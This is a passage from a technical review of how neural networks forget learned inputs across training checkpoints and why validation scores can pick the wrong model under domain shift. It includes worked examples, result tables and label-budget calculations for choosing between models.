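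Memorisation explains why the extra weight stopped helping, since weighting a rare example twenty times as heavily makes no difference once its loss is zero. In further simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the common groups were large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the true feature. When all groups were the same size, or when the simulation replaced the shortcut with noise, the largest models did best on the worst-performing group.

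These results do not mean that smaller models are safer in general. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without the extra weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. A person choosing from a pool of ordinarily trained models should therefore not expect the smallest to do best on rare inputs.

### Regions that a network learns and then loses

Shortcuts and memorisation leave rare regions that the network never learned properly. A network can also learn to classify some inputs correctly, then lose that ability as training continues. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, call this local overfitting and measure it by comparing the finished network with earlier versions. Developers routinely save these versions, called checkpoints, often after each epoch (a full pass through the training data).

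Let $T$ be a set of labelled examples that the network does not train on, $E$ the last epoch and $e$ an earlier one. Let $M_e$ be the examples in $T$ that the network gets wrong at epoch $e$, and write $\text{acc}(e, S)$ for its accuracy at epoch $e$ on a set $S$. Stern and colleagues define

$$F_e = \frac{\text{acc}(e, M_E)\,|M_E|}{|T|}, \qquad L_e = \frac{\text{acc}(E, M_e)\,|M_e|}{|T|}.$$

The forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of examples that the network gets right at epoch $e$ and wrong at the end. The learned fraction $L_e$ is the share that it gets wrong at epoch $e$ and right at the end. The examples it gets right both times make up a share $\text{acc}(e,T) - F_e$ of the total, which must equal $\text{acc}(E,T) - L_e$. Rearranging gives

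$$\text{acc}(E,T) = \text{acc}(e,T) + L_e - F_e .$$

Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 test examples right at some earlier epoch and 850 right at the end, but 40 of the original 800 are now wrong. It has kept 760, so the other 90 correct answers are new. Then $F_e = 0.04$, $L_e = 0.09$, and $0.80 + 0.09 - 0.04 = 0.85$. Accuracy alone would show the five-point gain but not the 40 losses.

Ordinary overfitting occurs when $F_e$ is larger than $L_e$, because accuracy then falls. Local overfitting requires only that $F_e$ be above zero, which is a rather easy condition to meet. Any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some examples, so a small forget fraction might reflect only random changes near the boundary between classes. Stern and colleagues address this by examining the examples that the finished network gets wrong. The network had classified many of them correctly for much of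 training, which random changes would not produce so often.

They found forgetting in every setting they tried, including convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on three image collections with different optimisers, even where test accuracy rose throughout training. Forgetting was worse under two conditions that textbook theory associates with overfitting, large models and scarce data. Small, base and large versions of the ConvNeXt network reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but the forget fraction grew with model size. A network trained on 10% of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, forgot considerably more than networks trained on larger portions.

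Wrong labels in the training data make forgetting much worse. When there are many of them, test accuracy often rises, falls and then rises again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent because the test error falls twice. Accuracy falls while the network is memorising the wrong labels. Stern and colleagues found that most of the examples gained in the second rise were ones that the network had got wrong before the fall. It never regained many of the examples it lost during the fall, so its final accuracy can match the earlier peak even though it makes different errors.

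Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network switched from right to wrong on each of its training examples. These counts show which examples are hard to retain. But a network that has memorised its whole training set can still switch from right to wrong on new examples, which are the ones that matter in use.

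Forgetting also occurs in language models. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of problems. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, an openly available model fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, solved 56.6% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its base model. However, 9.2% of all the problems were ones that the base model had solved and the fine-tuned model got wrong. Since accuracy still rose by 14.1 percentage points, the newly solved problems must make up 23.3% of the set.

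Li and colleagues also fine-tuned several small models, saved eight checkpoints of each, and counted the questions that some checkpoint solved but the final one did not. These made up 6.4% to 56.1% of a benchmark's questions, but the highest figures are misleading. They all come from GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice science test. A model that guessed at random at every checkpoint would answer about 90% of its questions correctly at least once in eight tries and 25% on the final try, so it would appear to have forgotten 65%. The model with the 56.1% figure had a final score of 25.3%, about what guessing would give. On OlympiadBench, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the range was 15.0% to 19.0%, which is better evidence that the models had lost some ability.

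### Combining earlier checkpoints

If earlier checkpoints have abilities that the final network lacks, combining them with it should recover some of the lost accuracy. In the example above, a perfect rule for switching between the earlier and final networks would keep the 850 correct answers and recover the 40 lost ones, raising accuracy to at most 89%. No such rule is available in practice, because nobody knows in advance which answers the final network will get wrong.

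Stern and colleagues use a cruder method, which they call Knowledge Fusion. They compute the forget fraction of every checkpoint on a labelled validation set and pick the checkpoint with the highest. They average its predicted probabilities with those of the checkpoints just before and after it, then mix the result with the final network's probabilities, using whichever weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, gives the best validation accuracy. They then treat the mixture as the final network and repeat the search until accuracy stops improving. Running several checkpoints for every prediction takes more time and memory, although 5% to 10% of the saved checkpoints give nearly all of the benefit. To avoid running several networks, they can train a single new one to reproduce the mixture's outputs, which is called distillation.

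On ImageNet, the method gained 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points over a single network, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. A simple alternative is to average checkpoints taken at equal intervals during training, regardless of what the network has forgotten.

| Network | Best single checkpoint | Equally spaced checkpoints | Checkpoints chosen by forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.74% | 75.72% | 76.52% |
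| ConvNeXt-L | 82.92% | 83.86% | 83.96% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.16% | 79.11% | 80.34% |
| MaxViT-T | 82.51% | 83.78% | 83.81% |

For ConvNeXt-L and MaxViT-T, equally spaced checkpoints did almost as well as those chosen by forgetting, so most of the gain may come just from averaging several models. For the other two networks, only choosing by forgetting gave a worthwhile gain. The effect of fusion also grew with the size of the ConvNeXt network. Accuracy changed by −0.04 points for the small version, 0.26 for the base version and 1.04 for the large version, in line with their forget fractions. The large version was the least accurate of the three before fusion and the most accurate after it.

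The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. Stern and colleagues relabelled 40% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, replacing each class with a fixed wrong one. A single network then scored 49.95% on correctly labelled test pictures, and the distilled version of the fused model scored 63.4%. On a version of the data with real mistakes made by human labellers, accuracy rose from 54.53% to 64.12%. With clean labels, the gain was about 1.4 points, from 78.85% to 80.29%. An ensemble of independently trained networks reached 82.13% on the clean data, but it takes several times as much computation to train. Old checkpoints are therefore worth keeping for a developer with a messy dataset and a limited budget.

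### Does a network forget the regions it will meet in deployment?

All of these measurements use test examples from the same distribution as the training data, apart from the deliberately wrong labels. They show that a network forgets some inputs, but not that it forgets the inputs it will receive from a particular hospital or warehouse. They also don't show that the forgotten inputs lie in the same region, because the forget fraction counts examples without measuring what they have in common.

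The same numbers of forgotten and newly learned examples can favor either checkpoint, depending on which regions they fall in. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 test examples come from region A and 50 from region B, and that the earlier checkpoint gets 765 right in A and 35 in B. By the end of training, the network has lost 25 examples in A and 15 in B, and all 90 of its new correct answers are in A. It now gets 830 right in A and 20 in B. Its accuracy on source data has risen from 80% to 85%, but its accuracy in B has dropped from 70% to 40%. In a deployment where half the inputs come from B, its accuracy would be 63.7%, compared with 75.3% for the earlier checkpoint. If the same losses and gains were spread across the regions in proportion to their size, the forget fraction would still be 0.04, but the final network would be five points better in both regions.

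*On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks* (Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall, 2025) analyses simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add, and finds that the examples they forget correlate with the ones that real networks forget. In this analysis, all else being equal, a network forgets an example sooner if most of the example's content lies along the directions in which the data vary most. If this holds in practice, the forgotten examples need not look unusual, which would make them harder for a person to anticipate. The earlier *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2024) left describing the forgotten examples to future work.

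Stern, Corn and Weinshall come closest to testing deployment in an experiment on fairness. They altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10, for example by removing colour, in 95% of the pictures in five of the ten classes and 5% of the pictures in the other five. The alteration thus became a shortcut for predicting the class. They then tested the networks separately on altered and natural pictures. When the alteration was a severe loss of resolution, fusion raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5% on natural pictures and from 52.0% to 53.0% on altered ones, so the gap stayed at about 28 points. When the alteration was the removal of colour, fusion raised accuracy by 0.8 points on natural pictures and hardly changed it on altered ones.

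Fusion therefore helped slightly on average but did not reduce reliance on the shortcut. The validation data also resembled the test data, an advantage that developers normally lack. The result makes sense if a network learns its shortcut early, as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, because the earlier checkpoints then rely on it too. Earlier checkpoints can restore what a network learned and later lost, but they can't help with a region it never learned.

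The training epoch that gives the best accuracy on the original test set may not be the best for shifted data. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022), one training run on CIFAR-10 reached its best accuracy on the original test set after 170 epochs, but its best accuracy on three other datasets with the same classes after 120, 84 and 57 epochs. Between epochs 57 and 170, the network must have started misclassifying at least as many images from the third dataset as it learned to classify correctly, even while it improved on the original test set. Other runs might differ. *Neural Coherence* (2025) similarly finds that stopping when source validation accuracy peaks gives lower target accuracy than the best available checkpoint.

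Other experiments found no such loss, and in one of them more training helped. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) describes a network tested on objects seen from unfamiliar angles and in unfamiliar light. Its accuracy on these kept rising long after accuracy on familiar views had levelled off, so stopping early would have been a mistake. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image model on one style of picture, such as clip art or photographs, and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose, levelled off below accuracy on the familiar style, and then declined only slightly, as did accuracy on the familiar style. Accuracy on adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered pictures, declined much more. On one dataset it peaked at about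 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary test accuracy climbed to about 90%.

Accuracy on shifted data can also rise while the model loses something, as it does on source data. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured how much better a model does on shifted data than its source accuracy would predict. They wrote this as

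$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on source and shifted data, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy typical of models with that source accuracy. Models pretrained on large collections had a clear advantage midway through fine-tuning. On a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set, the advantage had disappeared by the end, although accuracy on both kinds of data had kept rising. On two collections that differ more from ImageNet, part of it survived.

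At their peak, these models also got right 10% of the examples that every model in a large comparison group got wrong. They probably started getting some of those examples wrong by the time their advantage disappeared, which would be local overfitting on shifted data. This is an inference, because Andreassen and colleagues did not count these errors example by example.

None of these studies reports the forget fraction on target data by region. A developer could measure it with little effort by saving the checkpoints, collecting a sample of labelled inputs from the deployment setting, sorting them by region and computing $F_e$ and $L_e$ in each one. If the losses clustered in regions that are common in deployment, an earlier checkpoint could be a better choice than the final model, and it would require no extra training.

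## Why can a validation score pick the wrong model?

Most developers choose among trained models by validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on source data kept out of training. They train many versions with different settings, score each one and keep the best. They often decide when to stop training the same way, by keeping the checkpoint with the highest score. This works well if the deployment data come from the source distribution. Under domain mismatch, even a large validation set measures accuracy on the source data, which can differ from accuracy in deployment.

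Selection regret is the accuracy lost by deploying the chosen model instead of the best one in the candidate pool. In the cow and camel example, the background classifier has the higher source score, but choosing it gives a regret of 40 points on the farm where the animals stand on grass or sand equally often. A larger validation set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

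D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the source data favour the worse model. They argue that in many other failures the source data favour neither model, and the training procedure returns one or the other for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Models that tie on the source data

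D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out source data. This does harm when those models behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with no neural network in it. Let $I$ be the number of infected people, $S$ the number still susceptible, $N$ the population, $\beta$ the transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Then

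$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N \approx 1$ and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ and when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$. The two models fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 30%. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value of $D$ determined which solution the fitting procedure found, and some equally good fits had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

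To look for the same effect in image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs unlike its training data. Some used ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage, and one used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

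| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

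If the scores of the 50 ResNets follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies should differ by about half a point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Knowing which copy did best on ordinary images was little help in finding the best one for pixelated images. For every type of damage, the confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on damaged ones included zero.

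D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread of these copies' scores with the spread that would arise if errors fell at random among them. On ordinary images, the source domain, the two were about the same, so a developer who kept the copy with the top validation score may have been choosing mostly by luck. On ObjectNet the spread was larger than chance would produce, so some copies really were better there.

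Changing only the random seed does not always change accuracy much. The best and worst ResNets were probably only about a point apart on ObjectNet, although any two of them gave different answers on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative test for underspecification because it finds only some of the models that would fit the data.

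They found the effect in other fields too. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the versions relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In genetics, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British data by choosing differently among near-duplicate genetic markers. The correlation between the predictors' ranking on British people and their ranking on people from other backgrounds was only 0.135.

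Validation scores can tie even more exactly among different kinds of network. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a blue cube after training on pictures of blue balls and red cubes. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn solids, 18 of the 19 networks scored 100.00% on held-out source data, but their accuracy on new combinations ranged from 21.3% to 96.9%. A developer could not use validation accuracy to choose among the 18.

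### DomainBed and its three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways to choose a model trained on several domains for use on a domain that contributed nothing to training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed, whose first release had seven image datasets, each divided into several domains, and nine training methods. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method and target domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

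Source validation keeps the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, which is sensible if the target resembles them. Leave-one-domain-out selection hides each training domain in turn, as Fomin did with datasets of prompts, and keeps the settings that do best on the hidden domains. This is sensible if the target is another draw from the same family of domains. Oracle selection picks the model with the best accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare training methods, because a real developer who had those labels could train on them. They used it to see how much better a selector could do.

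The table gives average accuracy on the target domains. Plain training means minimising the average loss. The third column leaves out Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. The last column is for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

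| Selection rule | Plain training, all seven datasets | Plain training, without Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0% | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 36.3% |
| Target-data oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

This study is best known for finding that no method beat plain training by more than a point on average under any of the three selection rules. It also found that selecting models by their score on a held-out domain did worse than simple source validation, even though it seems closer to deployment. Most of the gap came from Colored MNIST, where this rule picked models that did worse than guessing. On the other six datasets, it was less than a point behind.

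Source validation can miss a good model, as it did with IRM on Colored MNIST. With source validation, IRM scored 51.8%, about the same as plain training at 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. The pool therefore contained IRM models that were far better on the target, but source accuracy did not identify them. On photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, oracle selection raised plain training from 47.2% to 52.7%.

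The oracle's results are not a strict upper limit. It could compare only the final checkpoint of each of 20 runs, and on one dataset it did slightly worse than source validation, so the true regret may be larger than these gaps.

Later benchmarks have mostly supported the result on plain training. Delzer and Bender list several that report mixed results for special methods, with plain training matching or beating some of them. The benchmarks have changed mainly in what they test. DomainBed's datasets differ mainly in picture style, collection method or camera position, and have no labelled rare groups. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added shifts between demographic groups, hospitals and backgrounds, and tested only whether one can predict which already trained models will work. Delzer and Bender limited the validation data, which are often scarce in medicine.

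### Do source and target accuracy rise together?

Validation scores would be a good guide even under domain mismatch if models with higher source accuracy usually had higher target accuracy. In a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, the models would then lie close to a rising line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

When models differ a lot, there is good evidence that the one with higher source accuracy also tends to do better on shifted data. BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet and more accurate on every stress test in the table above. D'Amour and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which scaling up both data and networks improved accuracy on many kinds of shifted data, closely in line with the gains on source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their plain training beat earlier published results on unseen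 domains because they used a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, which are all standard ways to raise source accuracy.

The evidence against a relation between source and target accuracy comes mostly from models with similar source scores. The relation was almost absent among the 50 ResNets, but among the BiT copies the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.47. Camposampiero and colleagues go further and describe a trade-off, in which models that do well on familiar combinations do badly on new ones, while those that do well on new combinations have usually not fitted the source data fully.

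Much of this disagreement disappears once the range of source scores is taken into account. Suppose that each extra point of source accuracy really does bring one extra point of target accuracy, and that individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of $s$ points. If the source scores in the pool have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the correlation between source and target accuracy is

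$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}} .$$

With the same line and a scatter of 2 points, the correlation is 0.93 in a varied pool ($\sigma = 5$) but 0.05 in a pool of nearly equal models ($\sigma = 0.1$). Developers can therefore trust validation scores to rule out a poor model, but not to choose among the finalists, where they do most of their deliberating.

This reconciles the two sides only where models with higher source scores also tend to have higher target scores. If a shortcut works in the source domain but fails in the target domain, the models that rely on it most can have the best source scores and the worst target scores. Comparing a wider range of models would then make the misleading pattern clearer.

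### When one out-of-domain test disagrees with another

A developer who chooses the model that passes a test from outside the source may still choose the wrong one, because deployment may differ from the source in another way. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned several sizes of two openly available models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of one dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on seven other datasets for the same task.

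After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest version of each model gave these results, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI, sentences from many genres | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail, science questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS, sentence pairs with nearly the same words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A developer who chose a model by its SNLI score would pick OLMo2, and one who also checked MNLI might switch to OPT. Switching would lower the score by 20 points, to no better than random guessing, if the deployment data resembled PAWS, but would raise it by 16 points if the data resembled SciTail.

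Models with better source accuracy tend to do better on several other tests at once, which could make any two tests look related. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the part of each result that source accuracy predicts. At each checkpoint $t$ in a fine-tuning run, they computed

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $s_t^{d}$ is the accuracy on test set $d$ and $f^{d}$ is a curve that predicts it from source accuracy. They then measured whether $e^{d}$ for one test set moved with $e^{d}$ for another. For some models and pairs of test sets it did, and for others the two moved in opposite directions. The same pair could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no clear trend by model size.

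These experiments cover one task and use models that newer systems have surpassed, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions were in the pretraining data. Still, the result undermines the common inference that passing one out-of-domain test means a model will handle other shifts too. The developer needs a separate reason to think that the deployment shift is similar to the one tested.

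In a related study, Camposampiero and colleagues compared three ways to choose a checkpoint from each training run with an oracle that picks the checkpoint most accurate on the new combinations of attributes. Choosing by source validation gave a test accuracy 9.26 points below the oracle's on average. Choosing by accuracy on one combination held out from training was slightly worse, at 9.97 points below, and a weighted mixture of the two scores did not beat source validation. As in DomainBed, source validation did better than a method that seemed closer to the real problem.

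A difference of 0.7 points is small beside a regret of more than nine, so this is weak support for source validation. The out-of-domain check also used a single combination, a narrow sample of what the model would meet, and compared only checkpoints of the same network. Their accuracy tables suggest that a held-out combination is more useful for choosing between kinds of network. On Shapes3D, where source validation produced an 18-way tie, the network with the highest score on the held-out combination (98.0%) was also the best on the final test (96.9%). The same network came first on both measures on three other datasets. However, they had built this network to process each attribute separately, so its lead was unusually large and easy to detect.

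### Validation with two examples per group

Developers who know which groups of inputs worry them, and have labels for those groups, can choose a model by its worst-group accuracy or by the average of its per-group accuracies. Both measures require enough validation examples from the rare groups, but the groups that cause trouble are often rare in the validation data for the same reason that they are rare in training.

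Delzer and Bender recreated this situation with sets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the more extreme version, a misleading cue matched the label in 98% of the images, so each of the two groups where they didn't match had eight training images and two validation images. One task was to detect breast cancer that had spread, using tissue images from two hospitals. Nearly all the cancer images came from one hospital and nearly all the healthy ones from the other. The best validation accuracy of any classifier was 99.0%. On a test set with equal numbers from each of the four groups, that classifier scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in its worst group.

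Averaging by group did not remove the problem. The same classifier's average group accuracy on the validation set was 75.0%, still almost 20 points too high. Two of the four groups have only two validation images each, so the score depends mostly on those four images. Each one can move the average by 12.5 points, while an image from a common group moves it by about a quarter of a point.

Suppose one model classifies 80% of the images in a rare group correctly and another classifies 50% correctly. With two validation images from the group and independent errors, the better model wins 56% of the time, the two tie 33% of the time, and the worse model wins 11% of the time. With dozens of candidates instead of two, some weak model is likely to get both images right by luck, and the selection rule will favor it.

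Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting models that rely on such cues, and ran most of them twice, once with accurate group labels and once with labels from an automatic tool. Some methods did better with the less accurate labels on some datasets. They think the most likely cause is that some validation groups had only two images, which they say makes selection by average group accuracy "inherently unreliable". They did not test this explanation directly, for example by enlarging only the validation groups, and the wrong labels could also have helped by chance during training. Even so, accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a model.

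### Predicting target accuracy without labels

Unlabelled target data are often easy to get. For example, a hospital has thousands of its own scans before a pathologist grades any of them to help choose a model. Several methods use such data to estimate which model will be most accurate. ODP-Bench compares ten of these methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models.

One of the simplest methods uses confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. It sets a confidence threshold on the source validation data, then predicts that accuracy on the target equals the share of target inputs above the threshold. Another uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. It assumes that this rate changes from source to target in the same way as accuracy does, and predicts accuracy from it. Yu and colleagues scored each method by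 the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Target data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with synthetic damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| A rebuilt ImageNet test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
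| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Blond men in celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Worst patient group in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. It worked on nearly every variant of ImageNet and CIFAR, but on tissue from another hospital it ranked the models in roughly reverse order. On each of the three subpopulation-shift datasets, at most one of the ten methods was effective. For these datasets, Yu and colleagues used the worst group as the target, the group a careful selector would most want to know about.

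Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures. Classifiers trained on the celebrity photographs learn that blond hair goes with women, and they label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Similarly, the background classifier from the cow and camel example would be as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel on sand, so a confidence method would still predict about 95% accuracy on a farm where the classifier scores 50%. Models that share a shortcut also agree with each other when they are wrong. In a further test, Yu and colleagues split a dataset into groups without a strong misleading cue, and five of the methods worked about as well as usual, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the view that shortcuts, rather than small groups as such, cause the failures.

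The ten methods don't include the ordinary rule of picking the model with the highest source accuracy, so these figures don't show how often the methods improve on it. A method can also have a good rank correlation across the whole pool because it sorts the weak models correctly, yet still make a poor first choice.

Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, trained models to estimate heart rate from video of a person's face, using 21 datasets that varied in activity, lighting and heart rate. For each new dataset, they picked the model whose internal activity on the new videos was most similar to its activity on its own training videos, which required no heart-rate labels. The average error was 6.89 beats per minute. Picking a model at random would have given an average error of 7.31, always picking the best would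 have given 5.55, and always picking the worst would have given 10.30. Compared with random choice, the method reduced the error by about a quarter of the difference between random choice and always picking the best.

Vance and Flynn's similarity measure had a correlation of about 0.78 with error, but they calculated this by holding the model fixed and varying the target dataset. The correlation therefore shows where a given model will do badly, whereas model selection requires comparing many models on one target. Vance and Flynn note that their measure tracked differences between training datasets less well than differences between target datasets.

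### What a selector needs to know

No rule that uses only source data can be right in every setting. Two farms might buy the same cow and camel classifiers, one based on background and the other on shape. The background matches the animal in 97% of pictures on the first farm and 50% on the second, so the background classifier is better for the first farm and the shape classifier for the second. Because the training set, validation set and model scores are identical for both farms, a source-only rule must pick the same classifier for both and will be wrong for one.

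Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every way of choosing a model assumes some relation between the training and target data, and that a developer cannot test this assumption in advance. This is true when the developer has no data from the target. The selector has to add information that narrows down what the target is like, and the amount needed depends on what is missing.

If the source data has enough examples to measure each model's accuracy in every region, the selector only needs to know what share of deployment inputs falls in each region. The selector can estimate those shares from unlabelled target inputs or ask a local person to estimate them. If a region is rare or absent in the source data, or the correct answers may have changed, someone usually has to label target examples.

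Knowing how the models work can replace some of these labels. A farmer who knows that the animals wander freely, and knows which classifier relies on the background, can choose without labelling any pictures. Developers seldom know so clearly what a network relies on, so someone usually has to check the models' answers on pictures from the farm.

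## How many deployment examples must a person label to pick the right model?

A few dozen labels can be enough, because choosing between models takes much less evidence than measuring how good each one is. Two models usually give the same answer, and labelling an input on which they agree doesn't show which is better. A person therefore needs to label only the inputs on which the models disagree.

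Finding those inputs requires no labels. In the cow and camel example, the developer would run both classifiers on a few hundred of the farm's pictures and list the ones they classified differently.

### Why disagreements are worth most

Take two classifiers that each choose between two answers. They disagree on 20% of deployment inputs, and one is 10 points more accurate than the other. With only two possible answers, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, $\Delta$ the gap in accuracy, and $q$ the share of disagreements on which the better classifier is right. The gap comes entirely from the disagreements, so

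$$\Delta = d\,q - d\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2d} = 0.5 + \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.75 .$$

Suppose a person labels $n$ disagreements drawn at random and keeps the classifier that is right more often. The choice goes wrong only if the better classifier is right on half of them or fewer, when the expected share is three quarters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, limits the chance that an average of $n$ independent yes-or-no results falls at least $t$ below its expected value to $e^{-2nt^2}$. Here $t = 0.25$, so

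$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le e^{-n/8} .$$

The bound on the probability of picking the worse classifier falls to 5% when $n = 8 \ln 20 \approx 23.97$, so a person who labels 24 examples on which the two classifiers disagree can pick the better one with at least 95% confidence.

Now suppose the person labels inputs drawn at random from the whole deployment stream. If $k$ of the $n$ inputs turn out to be disagreements, the chance of a wrong choice is at most $e^{-k/8}$. Each label multiplies this bound by $e^{-1/8}$ with probability 0.2 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.8. The labels are independent, so the average over all possible values of $k$ is

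$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \left(0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-1/8}\right)^n \approx 0.9765^{\,n},$$

which drops below 5% at $n = 126$. Random labelling therefore needs about five times as many labels, mainly because only one label in five falls on a disagreement.

Both figures are conservative. An exact binomial calculation, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives 9 labels on examples where the classifiers disagree, or just over 50 on randomly chosen examples. On the farm where the background classifier is 50% accurate and the shape classifier 90%, the two disagree on half the pictures, and the shape classifier is right on 90% of those. Labelling three of those pictures is enough to pick the shape classifier 97% of the time.

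For 95% confidence, the bound is about $6(d/\Delta)^2$ labelled disagreements, or a little over $6d/\Delta^2$ random labels, where $d$ is the fraction of inputs on which the models disagree and $\Delta$ is the difference in their accuracy. Labelling disagreements therefore helps most when the models rarely disagree. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of inputs and differ by one point in accuracy, 24 labelled disagreements are enough, but random labelling needs about 1,270 labels. If they disagree on 20% of inputs and differ by two points, even labelling only disagreements takes about 600 labels. A developer might reasonably give up then, since choosing the wrong model would lose only two points of accuracy.

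The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidate models. If 99 weaker candidates each disagree with the best one on 20% of inputs and trail it by 10 points, about 320 random labels are enough to pick the best one with 95% confidence. That is about two and a half times as many labels as choosing between two models takes, for 50 times as many candidates.

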